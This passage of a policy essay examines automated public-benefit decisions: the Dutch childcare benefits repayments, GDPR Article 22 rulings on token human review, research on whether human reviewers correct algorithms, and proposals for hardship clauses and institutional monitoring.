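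On 23 October 2019 the court reversed its interpretation, reading the same provisions as allowing the tax authority to weigh the consequences for the parent, and required it to do so. One of the two cases decided that day concerned a mother of five on a minimum income who faced repaying tens of thousands of euros, according to Nextens, a Dutch tax publisher. The court also let parents who had lost under the old interpretation ask for a new decision.

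In 2021 the judges apologised, writing that they could and should have changed course earlier. They maintained that parents who could account for nothing would have had to repay everything under either interpretation. Most legal scholars who have since written about the old interpretation think it was wrong, though a minority defend it. If the majority is right, the repayments were never legally correct. But for eight years, a program that set the benefit to zero after any shortfall would have matched the highest court's interpretation of the law, and an accuracy review would have confirmed its decisions.

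The rule's harshness was a separate problem from the tax authority's risk model, which treated foreign nationality as a sign of fraud. The Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2020), a letter in which the responsible minister apologised to parents, lists biased fraud investigations and disproportionate all-or-nothing rules as separate causes. If the authority had chosen whom to check by lottery, the parent with the €190 shortfall would still have had to repay thousands, and fairer repayments would not have stopped the authority from investigating foreigners more often.

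Parliament then added the missing safeguards to the benefits law. The tax authority must now weigh people's interests and avoid disproportionate results, and the law includes a hardship provision specifically for childcare benefits. Disputes in the highest court also fell sharply. In 2020 the court closed only nine childcare cases, six of them because the appeal was withdrawn.

### What European law asks of the human reviewer

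Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's main privacy law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. According to *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026), an organisation may automate such a decision only if this is necessary for a contract, the person explicitly consents or a law authorises it. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person has the right to give their view, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

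An organisation could try to avoid Article 22's restriction by having an employee sign whatever the computer produces. European data protection authorities said in their 2017 guidelines that human involvement must be more than "a token review". The EU's highest court went further in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling after the German credit agency. SCHUFA argued, in effect, that it only supplied scores and that banks made the decisions. But a low score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases", according to the passages quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank draws strongly on it. Otherwise, Article 22 might have applied to neither SCHUFA nor the bank.

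In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal heard claims from four drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud. Uber said that its software only flagged suspicious behaviour and that two employees then investigated. *Uber judgment*, a summary by the law firm BDK Advokati, explains that Uber failed to show how those employees had influenced three of the decisions, so the court treated them as fully automated. The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed the driver first.

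In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, partly for suspending drivers automatically between 2018 and 2022. Uber's software suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings, and persistently low ratings led to permanent removal. The Dutch regulator found a "complete absence of human intervention", according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the CNIL, the French regulator that received the original complaint. Uber disagrees and is appealing. It told Reuters that its policies include human reviews (Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*).

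The 2023 judgment is the more useful test for benefits agencies, because someone there usually signs the decision. It suggests that an agency must show what the reviewer contributed. In draft guidance from 2025, the Dutch regulator also argued that reviewers need real authority to overrule the computer and must use it when appropriate, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). The caseworker in the housing case has no such authority, so her signature would not make the decision a human one.

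But Article 22 would probably not save the family's home, even if the housing authority were in the EU. Parliament could authorise the automated decision by law, as long as the law includes suitable safeguards. The mother might then get to explain her situation to an official, but without a hardship clause, the official would still have to apply the 28-day limit.

The protection may also weaken. Since February 2026 Britain has allowed most significant automated decisions, subject to safeguards. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 from an individual right into a list of conditions under which organisations may automate decisions.

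### Control without approving every decision

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set two conditions for people to have what they call meaningful human control over an automated system when they do not make each decision themselves. The first, tracking, is that the system's behaviour responds to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, so that it would behave differently if their reasons were different. The second, tracing, is that at least one person involved in designing or running the system understands what it can do and is in a position to take moral responsibility for it.

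A system can respond to some reasons and miss others. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes a self-driving car that slows down, merges and gives way when it should, but ignores the driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. The housing program similarly responds correctly to the number of days a tenant has been away, but not to whether the flat is empty, which was parliament's reason for the rule.

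The tracing condition is easier to meet. An official who had read the Act and the proof and had the power to delay the launch would probably meet it.

Even a system that meets both conditions can treat people badly. If parliament knew that 300 patients a year would lose their support and wanted to save the money, the program tracks parliament's reasons quite well. Meaningful human control therefore helps show whose decision the program carries out, and the family can still object to that decision.

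Baum and colleagues mainly discuss AI agents that act too quickly for anyone to approve each step. They propose that the person in charge set rules and values in advance, including conditions under which the agent must stop and ask, then inspect what happened and revise the instructions. That person would be answerable for the results even if they were not at fault, because they had the chance to take precautions. This approach seems to suit benefits programs too. Its weakness is that someone must think of each condition first, so an authority also needs to learn from cases where the program did not stop.

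### Do reviewers correct the computer?

Many governments rely on people to catch automated systems' mistakes. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world, 23 of them laws or proposed laws. Canada, for example, requires a person to make the final decision when federal agencies use high-risk systems. Green found that, according to most research, people cannot reliably do the checking these policies expect. He also argues that the policies make it easier for governments to adopt bad algorithms and blame front-line staff for the harm.

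*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports a large experiment that supports part of this. The participants were 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who each chose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of applicants. Of these, 460 decided alone, 474 received advice from an AI that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 received advice from an AI that used both and strongly favoured men. Participants with the biased AI were as likely to follow its advice as those with the fair AI, even though they had been told that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

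The incentives may partly explain this. Participants earned more if the applicant they chose performed well, and in the researchers' tests the discriminatory models were correct about 92% of the time, compared with 85% for the fair ones. In later interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. Benefits officials might do the same if their managers judged them on how much money they saved.

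Other results are more mixed. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, describes a laboratory study in which people changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. Several studies of real courts, however, found that judges often overrode such advice, and one found that some judges did better than the algorithm. According to The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, child welfare workers have corrected mistaken advice. But reviewers may not step in where they are most needed. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites an experiment in which people were less likely to intervene when the recommendations were least accurate.

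Much of this research studies accuracy reviews, in which the researchers know the right answer. It provides less evidence on whether an official would depart from a rule that the computer applied correctly. Officials might be better at making such exceptions, because it is easier to notice that a mother is in hospital than that a risk score is slightly too high. They might also be worse, because they would have to defend an exception to their managers, but nobody would question them for following the rule.

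Human oversight also depends partly on which of a system's outputs go to reviewers, as *Beyond accuracy* (2026) points out. Agencies that use learned models often send reviewers the cases in which the model is least certain. A program that compares 40 with 28 is never uncertain, so this method would never select the family's case.

An authority could check whether its hardship reviews are real by recording how long officials spend on them, how often they make an exception and why. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends similar measurements and warns against treating a small number of complaints as good news. People may not know how to complain, or may be afraid to. PPC Land reports a survey in which nearly two in five residents of the Netherlands did not know they had a right to human intervention in automated decisions.

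### What discretion costs

Reviewing every decision would be slow and expensive. Correcting a Universal Credit award by hand took an hour and a half. If the housing authority spent as long on each of 2,000 cases a week, it would need 3,000 hours a week, or about 80 full-time officials. If the program sent them only households with a patient or a child, and these were a tenth of the total, eight officials would be enough. The Dutch regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024), recommended something similar in advice to the government, saying that automated decision-making must also take account of people's interests automatically.

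During hardship reviews, the authority would sometimes pay support for flats that turn out to be empty. This is probably acceptable, because the authority can try to recover an extra month's rent later but cannot easily give a family back its home.

Discretion also leads to unequal treatment. Dutch parents who settled could get a better result than parents with similar shortfalls whose cases went to judgment. The Council of State did not record the settlements or tell the lower courts about them, so other parents had little chance of asking for the same. A hardship clause would work better if officials had to give written reasons for granting or refusing an exception and the authority published important decisions without names.

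Bias is harder to prevent. In the experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues, Germans tended to prefer German applicants and Italians preferred Italian ones, and the fair AI did not remove this bias. *Man and machine* also cites a study of American sentencing in which a defendant's race helped to predict when judges would depart from an algorithm's advice. Officials who can only make exceptions in a tenant's favour could still discriminate by making them mostly for people like themselves. This risk is a strong reason to monitor who gets exceptions. It is only a weak reason to abolish them, because without exceptions every patient's household would lose its support.

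Parliament would also have to decide how far the clause extends. If it had considered hospital patients and refused to exempt them, an official who made an exception for all 300 would be overruling it. A clause limited to harms parliament did not foresee would avoid this problem, but would not help patients parliament had knowingly left out.

### Changing the rule for everyone

Green would replace reliance on individual reviewers with what he calls institutional oversight. Before adopting an algorithm for important decisions, an agency would have to justify it in writing and show evidence that any planned human review works. It could use the algorithm only after the public had a chance to examine the justification and the proposal received democratic approval. This process might have led somebody to look up how long people stay in hospital. It would not have revealed the effects of a disease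 that appeared years later, so the authority also needs a duty to monitor the rule's effects and a way to get the rule changed.

The Dutch regulator already requires the tax authority to check periodically whether its selection of people for investigation has become discriminatory. A wider duty to monitor would cover any serious harm, including harm from correct decisions. *Beyond accuracy* recommends recording in advance who can scrutinise a system and what triggers action. For example, parliament could require the housing authority to notify the minister once officials have made ten exceptions for the same reason. The minister would then have three months to propose an amendment or publicly defend the rule. With 300 patients a year, officials would reach ten exceptions in less than two weeks if they saw every case, and in about five weeks if they saw only a third.

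Amending the rule has several advantages over making exceptions. It helps people who never complain, treats patients alike, saves officials from deciding the same question hundreds of times and makes the change visible to voters. In the Netherlands, the finance ministry had discussed the problem with its repayment rule by 2012 but had no deadline for acting. The Venice Commission, which advises European governments on constitutional law, later recommended giving Dutch judges a way to alert the government and parliament to laws that cause systemic problems.

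Monitoring cannot replace hardship reviews, however. The first families would lose their homes before anyone noticed a pattern, and a harm that affects three households a year might never reach the threshold. The authority may not know about evictions unless the courts or landlords report them. Some cases are too unusual for parliament to write a sensible rule for them. A hardship clause can deal with these cases, and it can also supply evidence for an amendment if officials record the exceptions they make.

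An amendment should also cover people whom the old rule has already harmed. The Dutch court allowed parents who had lost earlier to get a new decision, but they had to ask for it. The new Universal Credit regulations did not apply to earlier periods. Automation could make repayment much easier. If the housing authority has kept its records, it can run the amended program on every past case and pay the difference without waiting for anyone to apply. The family would then get the rent support they missed, but parliament would still have to decide what to do about the home they lost.
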